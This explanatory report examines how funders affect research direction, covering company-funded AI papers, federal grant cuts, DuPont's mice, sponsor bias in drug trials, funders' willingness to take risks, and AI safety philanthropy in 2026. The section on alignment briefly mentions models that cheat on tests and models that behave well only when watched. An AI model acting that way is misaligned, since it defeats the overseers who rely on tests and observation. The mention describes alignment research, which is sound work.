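Gnewuch and Ruas studied funding directly through the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of the papers acknowledged a company, 51% acknowledged only public or nonprofit funders, and the rest listed no funding. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. One explanation they suggest is that companies had begun to release important work on their own websites instead of at conferences.

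| | Company funding | Other funding | No funding listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Average age of the work cited, in years | 4.79 | 4.92 | 5.03 |
| Share of citations going to the ten most-cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |

The median company-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the median paper with other funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each.

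Dividing the h-index by the number of papers favours small groups. Suppose two groups have the same citation pattern, with 10% of papers cited at least 100 times and 5% cited at least 200 times. A group of 1,000 papers then has an h-index of 100, which is 10% of its paper count, while a group of 4,000 has an h-index of 200, which is 5%. The smaller group therefore scores twice as high. The company-funded group was by far the smallest of the three, so the medians are a fairer comparison.

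The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weak. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but the tendency to cite papers from the same group was stronger in each of the other two groups. The average age of cited work differed by only about three months between company-funded papers and those with no funding listed. In a field where new methods spread quickly, a small difference in topics could account for that gap.

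The spread of citations across fields gives a little evidence about research direction. Company-funded papers had the most concentrated citations, but by only two points over papers with other funding. Those papers were three points more concentrated than papers with no funding. Having any funder was therefore associated with about as much narrowing as having a company rather than another funder.

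This evidence does not separate the effects of cash, hiring and computing power. An acknowledgement can refer to a grant, a student's fellowship or free computing time. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may gain citations by recruiting people who already have large networks, and by releasing software that others use, such as PyTorch, a machine-learning library created by Meta. A paper can become famous for introducing a useful tool even if its funder did not change what anyone else wanted to study. But a free tool, like other in-kind support, can influence which problems people choose, even if the company has never paid them.

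### Social media research

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records and found that 49% of the papers had at least one author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X.

Only 21% of the authors had a company connection, not half, as that result might suggest. If connections were distributed at random, a paper with three authors would have a 51% chance of including at least one author with a connection, and a paper with six would have a 76% chance. Topics that need big teams would therefore seem more closely linked to industry even if companies had no interest in them.

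Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five topics by the earlier work they cited. Company ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on platform dynamics, which could reveal harms caused by the platforms. There were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, but each received about half as many citations.

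This fits the worry that companies draw attention to users' choices and away from their own products. But the platform papers mostly used terms about the structure and dynamics of networks. Scientists can study these with mathematical models or public data, so some scientists may never have needed a company's help. The label "platform dynamics" may suggest that the papers were more about Facebook's recommendation system than they were.

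Employment probably explains little of the pattern, since it was the rarest tie. Past collaboration was the most common, followed by funding. A collaborator can offer data or the chance to run an experiment on the platform, which might matter more to a social scientist than a grant. Data access is a less obvious explanation for the many ties in misinformation research, where a typical experiment asked people whether they would share false headlines. Researchers can run such experiments with volunteers recruited outside the platform, so funding may have mattered more there.

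Most of the support also went to a small group of authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author was funded by or collaborated with each company, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie to a company. Companies may have helped those scientists become prominent, or sought out scientists who already were. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the ties changed anyone's research priorities or whether companies picked people whose priorities already suited them.

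## Who funds the work and what gets published

A funder that lets scientists choose their own problems can still limit who learns the results. Scientists choose their next problems partly based on what others have published, so publication norms (what a research community discloses, how soon, and who can withhold it) can also affect a field's direction. The biologists Stern studied accepted lower pay for jobs that let them publish. Many scientists would therefore presumably resist a sponsor who wanted secrecy, though they are less able to do so when their other funding runs out.

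### Sudden cuts to federal programmes

Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, studied what university researchers did when that happened. They used grant records from 22 American universities for 2001–2017, which list everyone paid from a research grant, including students. They linked these people to patents, biomedical papers, and tax records showing where they later worked.

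They then found 61 federal programmes with a narrow focus, such as cardiovascular disease research, whose funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. About 1,300 researchers had been getting more than half their money from one of these programmes, and 16,700 others relied on programmes that never had such a cut.

The cuts can serve as a natural experiment because agencies typically made them to free money for some other programme, not because a field had run out of ideas. Programme funding returned to its old level within three years, and patenting and start-ups in the same technologies and industries didn't change elsewhere in the economy. The researchers' own federal funding fell by 28% and stayed down after the programmes had recovered, probably because those who needed a new grant during the cuts lost students or turned to other sponsors.

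Babina and colleagues compared the change among affected researchers with the change among the others. The last column of the table gives the difference.

| Outcome, per person per year | Average | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company | 0.23% | −0.18 points |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | 0.23% | +0.26 points |
| Biomedical papers | 0.302 | −0.047 |
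| Basic biomedical papers | 0.085 | −0.022 |
| Biomedical papers that a patent later cites | 0.043 | +0.012 |

Patenting roughly doubled, while work at new high-tech companies fell by about 80%. Babina and colleagues count anyone who worked at such a company in its first year as a founder, so their measure includes early employees. The fall in work at new companies was clear only among graduate students and postdocs. The fall in papers came from professors, who published 0.22 fewer a year than their average of 1.21.

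The overall fall in papers is the least certain of the main results. It was no longer statistically significant when Babina and colleagues allowed for correlated outcomes among researchers in the same department or programme. The falls in basic papers, highly cited papers and papers in leading journals remained significant after the same adjustment. All of these figures exclude papers outside biomedicine, so they would not show a fall in physics papers, for example.

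The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to research direction. Basic papers fell by 26%, while papers later cited in patents rose by 29%. These estimates are based on changes within the same researchers' work over time, so they can't come from private funders choosing people who had always done more applied work. The measure of basic research is crude because it depends mostly on how few clinical terms a paper contains. Even so, these results are some of the better evidence that a change in funding alters what established researchers produce.

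### Why patents rose while start-ups fell

The affected researchers lost 14% of their total funding. This was less than they lost in federal money, so they must have replaced some of the federal money from other sources. In fields where private money was fairly common, their private funding rose by 29%, although that estimate is imprecise. Babina and colleagues consider three explanations for what followed.

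| Explanation | Patents | High-tech start-ups | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers had less money to work with | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Research became more applied | More | More | Fewer basic ones |
| Private sponsors claimed the results | More | Fewer | Fewer |
| What happened | More | Fewer | Fewer |

They favour the third explanation, though they think all three may have played a part. Researchers on a federal grant are usually free to publish a result or build a company on it. Sergey Brin and Larry Page developed Google's original search algorithm as students on a federal grant, and the government claimed no rights to it. A company that pays for research wants something its competitors can't have, so it asks for a patent or a licence. The students who did the research then can't start a company with the same idea.

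University contracts support this account. Under one contract between New York University's medical centre and a company, the company owns the results and treats them as confidential. Harvard's milder standard contract gives the sponsor an option to negotiate a licence to Harvard's own patents. University contract officers told Babina and colleagues that companies usually push for stricter terms than the standard ones. Among company-owned patents from the universities' research, the owner had funded the work in over 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% if ownership were random.

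The cuts led to about 39 more patents per 10,000 researchers a year, but companies owned or co-owned only about five of them. Universities could have licensed many of the others to sponsors, which the ownership figures wouldn't show.

The change in funding also looks small for such a large effect. On average, the private share of a researcher's money rose by three percentage points. If this meant that 300 of every 10,000 researchers switched entirely from federal to private money, nearly 9% of those 300 would have to become inventors on a patent each year because of the switch to produce the 26 extra inventors in the table. The sample averaged less than one patent a year per 100 professors. Perhaps private sponsors chose the few researchers with something to patent, or perhaps researchers short of money tried harder to sell what they had.

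In a simple count, private money doesn't appear to produce more patents than federal money. Across all the grants at these universities, there were about 9 patents per 1,000 people on private awards and 13 per 1,000 on federal ones. This isn't a fair test, because federal awards were larger and "private" covers nonprofit funders as well as companies, including, for example, a cancer charity that insists on publication.

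The cuts seem to have produced more patents of the usual quality. Babina and colleagues estimate that about 65% of the extra patents fell in the low-citation group, compared with 68% of all patents in the sample. They describe the extra patents as lower in quality because most received few citations, but most university patents receive few citations.

An earlier version of the study, *The Color of Money* (2020), used a different method, predicting the federal share of each researcher's funding from increases and cuts in programme budgets. A higher federal share led to less patenting, more high-tech entrepreneurship and a better chance of staying in academia. It also made researchers less likely to join an established company, whereas the 2023 article found no consistent effect on jobs at older companies. The two versions agree on patents and start-ups, but they use records from the same universities,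 so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### Delay and secrecy

Papers and patents are only indirect evidence of secrecy, because a researcher may publish less for lack of money. Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2015), in *Delay and Secrecy*, studied restrictions on disclosure directly among German academics and concluded that the evidence strongly supports the worry that industry sponsorship puts disclosure at risk.

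They also adjusted for academics' choice to seek outside money, since those who care little about publishing may be more willing to take company money. The adjustment depends on assumptions about why people seek sponsors, so the result is weaker evidence than that from a sudden budget cut. But it concerns secrecy itself, which the American grant records don't cover.

A short delay in publication, which most standard university contracts allow, will rarely change which problems a field works on, but permanent secrecy can keep people on a problem that someone has already solved or shown to be hopeless. Suppose a sponsored laboratory finds that a promising approach doesn't work, and five other laboratories are about to spend a year each on it. If the sponsor holds the paper back for two months, the five waste ten months of work between them, compared with five years if the sponsor never allows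 publication.

### Opening access to patented mice

Researchers also need the materials behind a published result. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch a gene on or off in a chosen tissue, and Onco mice were prone to cancer. Scientists could read about these mice in journals, but to use them they had to buy costly licences and report to DuPont every year on their progress, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). DuPont also wanted a share of the income from later discoveries.

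The NIH reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in 1998 and Onco mice in 1999. Academics could then get a mouse by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee. DuPont kept its patents, and the NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* says the company could still profit from commercial uses.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) treated the agreements as a natural experiment. Scientists who create a new mouse publish a paper describing it, and those who use the mouse later normally cite that paper. The study tracked citations to 2,171 such papers. Most described mice made by other methods, which the agreements didn't affect, so these papers served as the comparison group.

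In *Économie de la science*, a lecture on the study, Aghion (2016) gives estimates of how much yearly citations changed relative to the comparison group.

| Citing papers | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| Lead scientist had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| Lead scientist had cited the mouse before | +14%, not clearly different from zero |
| With keywords new to research on that mouse | +26% |
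| With only familiar keywords | −8%, not clearly different from zero |

The increase came mainly from newcomers and work on topics that nobody had linked to that mouse before. The American Economic Association's explanation is that a laboratory with a licence could carry on with its usual research, but one with an unusual idea wouldn't pay a high price for an experiment that might fail. Cheap access made such experiments worth trying. The 2009 draft of *Of Mice and Academics* also found that the two agreements had different effects. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to get, and opening access to them led to more basic research. Scientists could already get Onco mice informally, but applied work with them risked a dispute with DuPont, and the agreement on those mice led to more applied research.

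In this study, a newcomer is anyone new to a particular mouse, so some newcomers had probably been using other mice. Their switch would still be a change of direction, but part of the gain for research on Cre-lox and Onco mice would be a loss for other research. The study also has only 28 papers describing Cre-lox mice and 102 describing Onco mice, so a few popular mice could strongly influence the estimates.

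Murray and colleagues found no fall in the number of engineered mice scientists created after the rewards from patents shrank, even though patents are supposed to encourage invention. But these scientists were mostly academics, who had other reasons to create mice. A company deciding whether to develop a tool like Cre-lox might react differently.

Only the conditions of access to the mice changed. The mice and the patent holder stayed the same, and the result did not require a change in who paid for the research. This is good evidence that access terms can affect a field's direction, including the work of people who never took the company's money.

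### Biased conclusions and the choice of question

In medicine, sponsors usually publish their trials, at least the successful ones, and the worry is about what the papers conclude. The main review of the evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

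Cochrane reports its results as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means an outcome was 1.27 times as common in industry-sponsored studies as in others.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on benefits favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | Moderate |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | Very low |
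| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | Not rated |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked well, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies did at least as well as independent ones on the usual checks of research methods, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug.

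Part of that gap could come from the choice of question, since companies tend to avoid comparisons they might lose. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists four ways sponsors can influence a study: the framing of questions, the study's design, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Any of the first three could contribute to the risk ratio of 1.27 for results, while spin would affect the ratio of 1.34 for conclusions.

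The last row of the table is easier to interpret. If 80 of every 100 independent studies drew conclusions that matched their results, only about 66 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The choice of question can't explain this gap, because each study's conclusions are compared with its own results. The gap is evidence of bias in how authors describe their findings, but it doesn't show whether the sponsor changed the field's direction.

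Industry-sponsored studies can report smaller benefits than other studies yet draw favourable conclusions more often, as in animal research on statins, a class of cholesterol drugs. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in studies that industry hadn't paid for. However, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others, though this difference could be due to chance. A company has good reason to want accurate results from animals, since it will lose a lot of money if it takes a useless drug into human trials.

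More recent trials still tend to favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of those funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Highly cited trials are a biased sample, since doctors are more likely to cite trials of treatments that work. Most of the 409 made their full protocol available, but the study classed the data as available in only five. Outsiders could therefore usually check what the researchers had planned, but would find it harder to reanalyse the results or use the data for a different question.

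### What AI companies stopped publishing

AI companies used to describe their leading language models in some detail. In 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 that gave its size, 175 billion adjustable numbers called parameters, and listed the sources of its training text. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted both, along with the hardware, the amount of computing and the training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Google similarly published the size of its PaLM model in 2022 but withheld that of PaLM 2 a year later.

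The leading American companies still publish a good deal about their best models, including test scores and long reports on safety testing. They usually leave out the information someone would need to rebuild a model or trace its behaviour to its training data. Outsiders can question these models through the companies' services, but they can't examine the parameters. As with DuPont's mice, this makes some research much easier than other research. A university group can easily study how a model answers medical questions, but it would struggle to find out which training texts led to a wrong answer. Some companies release models that anyone can download, which makes more kinds of research possible, but they often withhold the training data.

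Company money alone can't explain the change, since OpenAI was already a company with a large corporate investor when it published the details of GPT-3. The models had become far more valuable by 2023, so OpenAI had more to lose by helping its competitors. The secrecy also fits its stated concern about safety, because a more capable model is more dangerous if misused.

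## Which funders take risks

Funders also differ in how willing they are to back work that will probably fail but would matter greatly if it succeeded. That willingness can affect a field's direction even when the funder has no favourite topics, because scientists who expect reviewers to reject risky ideas will propose safer ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private programme that awards grants quickly. In that survey, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands didn't constrain them.

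*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects in 1980. Reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work, but thought the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result. Public money paid for this risky project only because Capecchi ignored the reviewers and had good data before the grant ran out.

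According to IFP's *American Science Should Take a Lot More Risks* (2025), NIH reviewers rejected one application after another from Katalin Karikó, who later won a Nobel Prize for her work on messenger RNA. Stories like hers leave out the scientists whose risky projects failed, so they can't show how often cautious reviewers are wrong.

### Measuring novelty and risk

A high failure rate doesn't prove that a funder takes risks, because bad ideas fail too. In this invented example, each funder backs 100 projects.

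| Projects | Number that succeed | Value of each success | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 3 | 240 |
| Bold | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Badly chosen | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Bold projects and badly chosen ones fail equally often. They differ only in the value of their successes, which may take decades to become clear. Failed projects also often produce no paper, so a study of publications will miss many of them.

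Novelty is easier to measure because a researcher can do it as soon as a paper appears. One common approach looks for unusual combinations of earlier work. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, took every pair of journals that a paper cites and calculated

commonness = actual number of times the pair occurs / number expected by chance.

Suppose all the papers in one year contain a million such pairs. If a geology journal is in 1% of them and an immunology journal is in 2%, the two would be paired about 200 times by chance. If they are actually paired 20 times, their commonness is 20/200, or 0.1. Wang and colleagues ranked each paper's pairs by commonness and used the one a tenth of the way up from the least common. The lower that pair's commonness, the higher the paper's novelty score.

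Novel work isn't always risky. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Few doctors believed the idea, but it was fairly simple to test. By contrast, the teams racing to make human insulin in bacteria in the late 1970s already had the basic gene-splicing methods but could easily have failed on technical details or lost the race.

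Citations are a poor substitute for either measure because they show what other scientists noticed. *Triadic Novelty* (Ai, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025) examined research on philanthropy and nonprofit organisations. It found that papers connecting distant topics consistently gained recognition, but papers introducing a new topic often got little unless others took it up later. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) warns that funders who rely on citations may favour fashionable subjects over more unusual work. Judging funders by their highly cited papers could introduce the same bias.

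### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grant holders

In the best-known study of funders' willingness to take risks, Azoulay and colleagues compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar biologists who depended on the NIH.

The standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and pays for a particular project. Reviewers usually want preliminary results, and the money stops if the grant isn't renewed. Hughes chooses people instead of projects, usually appoints them for five years at first, and lets them drop an idea that isn't working. Scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of funding. These terms are close to the ones that encourage exploration in Manso's theory.

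The first Hughes review also seems as lenient as its scientists believe. Hughes ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% at the second. How much a scientist had published since the last decision helped predict the outcome of the second review but not the first.

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of the runners-up, so they compared the appointees with 393 biologists who had won early-career prizes from foundations such as Pew and Searle. These prizes were too small to fund a laboratory, so the winners still needed NIH grants.

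The Hughes scientists had stronger records even before their appointments. To allow for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from characteristics such as highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex and type of laboratory. They then gave each prize winner a weight:

weight = chance of appointment / (1 − chance of appointment).

Suppose ten prize winners each have a 50% chance of appointment and a weight of 1, while another 40 each have a 20% chance and a weight of 0.25. The first ten then publish one more highly cited paper a year than before, and the other 40 don't improve. The average improvement across all 50 is 0.2 papers a year without weights and 0.5 with them. If Hughes scientists improve by 1.2, weighting lowers the estimated effect of the appointment from 1.0 to 0.7.

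Azoulay and colleagues dropped 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group. In their preferred estimates, they compared how much each scientist's output changed after the appointment date.

| Papers, ranked by citations | Effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Top 25% | +31% |
| Top 5% | +55% |
| Top 1% | +97% |

The increase was largest for the most cited papers, but the estimate for the top 1% is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 215%, and a simpler, unweighted before-and-after comparison gives an increase of 44%.

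Hughes scientists also had about 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had published before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign of riskier work, because picking more talented people shouldn't by itself lead to more failures. But with the same kind of weighting, the Hughes scientists' total output was also about 26% higher, so their flops per paper were only 4–9% higher. This makes the flops weaker evidence of risk-taking than they first appear.

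The study also used the subject keywords that the National Library of Medicine assigns to papers. The keywords had an average age of 23 years, and those of the Hughes scientists were about 3% younger than the prize winners', or roughly seven months. About 8.5% of the keywords in the Hughes scientists' later papers had already appeared in their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners, and the difference remained after weighting. These results, the most relevant to research direction, suggest that the Hughes scientists moved to newer topics, but not very far.

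### Did Hughes just pick unusual people?

Hughes may have chosen scientists who were about to do remarkable work anyway, and the study's design only partly addresses this. Comparing each scientist with his or her own earlier record removes lasting differences in talent or ambition. The weighted groups had similar trends before the appointments and for about three years afterwards. The gap opened only after four or five years, as one would expect if people needed time to start new projects. Bold scientists also had less chance to sort themselves into the programme, because they couldn't apply themselves and universities nominated them for a small number of places.

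But the committee read each candidate's plans, so it may have recognised that some were ready to branch out before their papers showed it. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Even if the appointments caused the change, their terms may be only part of the reason. Hughes gives its scientists generous budgets, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH grant holders. Their laboratories may also have attracted better students. The 73 Hughes scientists trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90.

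The study is also a less direct comparison of philanthropy and government than it seems, because everyone in the comparison group had won foundation money too. They lacked long, flexible support on the scale that Hughes provides.

### What happens to risky grants at the NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied risk within the NIH using 103,164 periods of standard grant funding between 1980 and 2015, of which the NIH renewed about 45%. They scored the papers from each grant on four kinds of risk, then compared renewal rates for the riskiest and safest tenths, adjusting for the scientist's age, record, institution and review panel.

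| Kind of risk | What counts as risky | Renewal rate of riskiest tenth compared with safest |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven results | A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | −9.5 points |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but not the research it built on | −11.1 points |
| Change of topic | Pairs of keywords that are new to the scientist | −6.9 points |
| Standing apart | Pairs of keywords not found in the grants of close peers | −4.0 points |

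Scientists who changed topic were less likely to have their NIH grants renewed, and the penalty was about as large when they had proposed the change in the original application. This gives scientists a reason to return to familiar problems, so it could affect which problems they work on even though the NIH lets them propose their own topics.

Risky grants were less likely to be renewed, but grants whose papers used keyword combinations new to all of biomedicine were more likely to be renewed, by about the same amount. NIH reviewers seem to favor new ideas if they look safe.

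Some of the measures could be counting poor work as bold work. If two grants each produce one excellent paper, the grant whose other papers are much weaker counts as riskier. A reviewer who prefers the more consistent grant may be rewarding better results. For disruption, most of the gap in renewal rates came from the least disruptive grants, which were renewed unusually often. The renewal rate for the most disruptive tenth was only 2.2 points below that of the middle group.

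Azoulay and Greenblatt don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They couldn't see rejected first applications, or tell whether the NIH had refused a renewal or the scientist hadn't asked for one. They think the true penalty for risky research is probably larger, because the riskiest proposals may never have won a first grant. The penalty tended to be larger for new investigators and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, so established scientists seem to have more freedom to take risks.

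Some caution is reasonable in a funder that has to account for public money. Azoulay and Greenblatt examined whether the NIH was too cautious by looking at the grants it renewed. Patents cited papers from the riskier grants more often, which suggests that risky projects had to meet a higher standard. But a few very successful grants could raise the average, and the average doesn't show how the risky grants that narrowly missed renewal would have done.

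Reviewers also appear to be cautious. In an experiment described in *Peer review* (2022), scientists scored proposals after reading invented comments attributed to other reviewers. The risks in a proposal predicted their scores better than its strengths did. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reported that proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win NIH funding. They also tended to resemble ideas the NIH had funded before. If more scientists write proposals this way, the NIH could end up funding more conventional projects without changing its rules.

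### Competitive grants and block funding in Japan

If reviewers discourage bold work, scientists should be bolder with money that they don't have to compete for. Japan offers a good test because its professors have traditionally received both competitive grants and block funding through their universities. The block funding came with few conditions and didn't depend on past results. In the early 2000s, a professor's unit got roughly $15,000 to $35,000 a year from it.

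Wang and colleagues surveyed scientists in Japan about papers published between 2001 and 2006, asking what share of each project's money came from each source. Their main analysis covers about 1,300 papers. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the university. Most outside money came from government grants, but the category also includes money from companies and foundations.

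Competitive projects were more novel on average, although the researchers had expected them to be less novel. The difference was 0.35 on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2, which means the unusual journal pair used to score a paper was about 30% less common. The result differed between senior and junior scientists. The table shows novelty relative to that of senior scientists on block funding.

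| | Block funding | Competitive funding |
|---|---|---|
| Associate and full professors | 0 | +0.60 |
| Assistant professors | +0.71 | +0.37 |

Senior scientists' work was more novel with competitive funding, while junior scientists' work was more novel with block funding. Competitive funding was also linked to more novelty among men and less among women, but only about 5% of the scientists were women, and that result weakened when Wang and colleagues defined competitive funding differently. The evidence was weaker still for scientists outside Japan's seven most prestigious universities.

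Reviewers may trust an unusual idea more when it comes from someone with a reputation. Junior scientists may expect this and submit only their safer ideas. Wang and colleagues couldn't separate these two explanations because they had no data on rejected proposals. In either case, a country that moves money from block funding to competitive grants could get more novelty from established scientists and less from junior scientists, who will later run the field.

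Wang and colleagues also tried to separate selection from the effect of having the grant. They reasoned that funding couldn't have changed a project that went as planned, so any difference among those projects should come from selection. Among these projects too, the competitively funded ones were more novel overall, which suggests that the competitions picked more novel ideas. Among projects that changed course, the disadvantage for junior scientists was larger, perhaps because they felt bound to deliver what they had promised. But this test misses scientists who made their plans safer before they applied, since their projects could go as planned even though the funder had influenced their topics.

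The survey also had a response rate of only 27%, and it covered only projects that had produced at least one paper. If block funding paid for more of the risky projects that failed without producing a paper, the survey would understate how much risk block funding supported.

### Foundations could take more risks, but do they?

Foundations don't have to defend failed projects to a legislature, so they could take more risks than public agencies, and some say they do. In the Physics Today article *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding*, Cynthia Friend, president of the Kavli Foundation, says that philanthropy works best when it pays for ideas that may fail and that government or industry might not fund. She says scientists need early evidence that an idea works before they can win federal money. If so, foundations take the early risk, and public agencies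 fund the ideas that have shown some evidence of working.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly compare the novelty of foundation and government grants. The Hughes study comes closest, but it covers one exceptional foundation and scientists appointed thirty years ago. Murray's finding that most large gifts go to already well-funded fields is a reason to doubt that donors in general favour risky work. The recent federal cuts may also be making foundations more cautious. Physics Today reports that they are setting up programmes to keep young researchers employed and threatened projects going, which leaves less money for risky new research.

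Public agencies have tried to take more risks too, but often on a small scale. In 2021 the NIH made 106 awards under its programmes for high-risk research, worth $329 million over five years, or 1.8% of what it spent on standard grants awarded that year. The NIH also offers many small exploratory grants, but according to a commentary published by Brookings (2023), these are too short to encourage risk. Scientists use them to prepare for a standard grant, so they need publishable results quickly.

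A public agency may avoid risky research even when it was set up to fund it. The European Union created the European Research Council in 2007 to support high-risk, high-gain research. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) used the novelty of applicants' earlier papers as a sign of risk-taking. They found that the council was less likely to fund scientists with a record of novel work, especially those early in their careers.

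How a funder chooses projects may matter more than its stated aim. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of 10. A safe proposal gets 7 from everyone, while a bold one gets 10, 10, 5, 4 and 3, for an average of 6.4. A funder that goes by the average will choose the safe proposal, even though two reviewers gave the bold one a 10.

The Villum Foundation, a private funder in Denmark, hides applicants' names from the reviewers in its programme for untested ideas. Each reviewer can cast one decisive vote for an exceptional proposal, and the foundation's board gives those proposals the highest priority, according to its *Villum Experiment*. The Austrian Science Fund, a public agency, also hides applicants' names in its 1000 Ideas programme. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes how the fund's scientific board first checks whether each idea is both plausible and risky enough. The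 Austrian programme and ARPA-E, which lets expert managers back projects on their own judgment, show that public agencies can choose terms that favour risk, but such programmes are a small part of public research funding.

Both kinds of funder could learn more by running experiments on their own procedures. In another commentary for Brookings (2023), Azoulay proposes four randomised trials of changes to NIH peer review. If the NIH randomly assigned similar proposals to its usual panels and to panels with a decisive vote, any difference in the projects chosen would come from the review rules, since the funder and the applicants would be the same.

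## Who pays for AI alignment research in 2026

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. They study, for example, models that cheat on tests and models that behave well only when their input suggests someone is watching. Alignment is part of the field of AI safety, which also covers misuse, model security and advice to governments.

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own alignment teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, university groups and government institutes also do this work. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to its publication *The Alignment Project*. Most funders report what they give to AI safety as a whole, so the totals cover more than alignment research.

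### Philanthropic money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, with amounts for 2025 and expected amounts for 2026. Manifund, an online platform where donors fund projects in public, is one of the 13. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
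| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409m | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60m | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | Not given | $30m | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not given | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m | 3% |
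| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | $45m | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15m | $40m | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m | 1% |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | $11m | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | Not given | $10m | 0.5% |
| Manifund | Users of its platform | $6m | $8m | 0.4% |
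| Transformative AI Fund | The former Long-Term Future Fund and new donors | $1.2m | $4m | 0.2% |
| Total | | $566m | $1,852m | |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 54% of the expected 2026 total, down from 72% of the 2025 total. But the fall depends partly on weak estimates for the next two largest funders. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it hadn't published a list of them by November. The $200 million estimate for Longview was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. If the foundation gives $130 million and Longview directs $75 million, the amount it directed to all causes in 2025, Coefficient's share is 62%.

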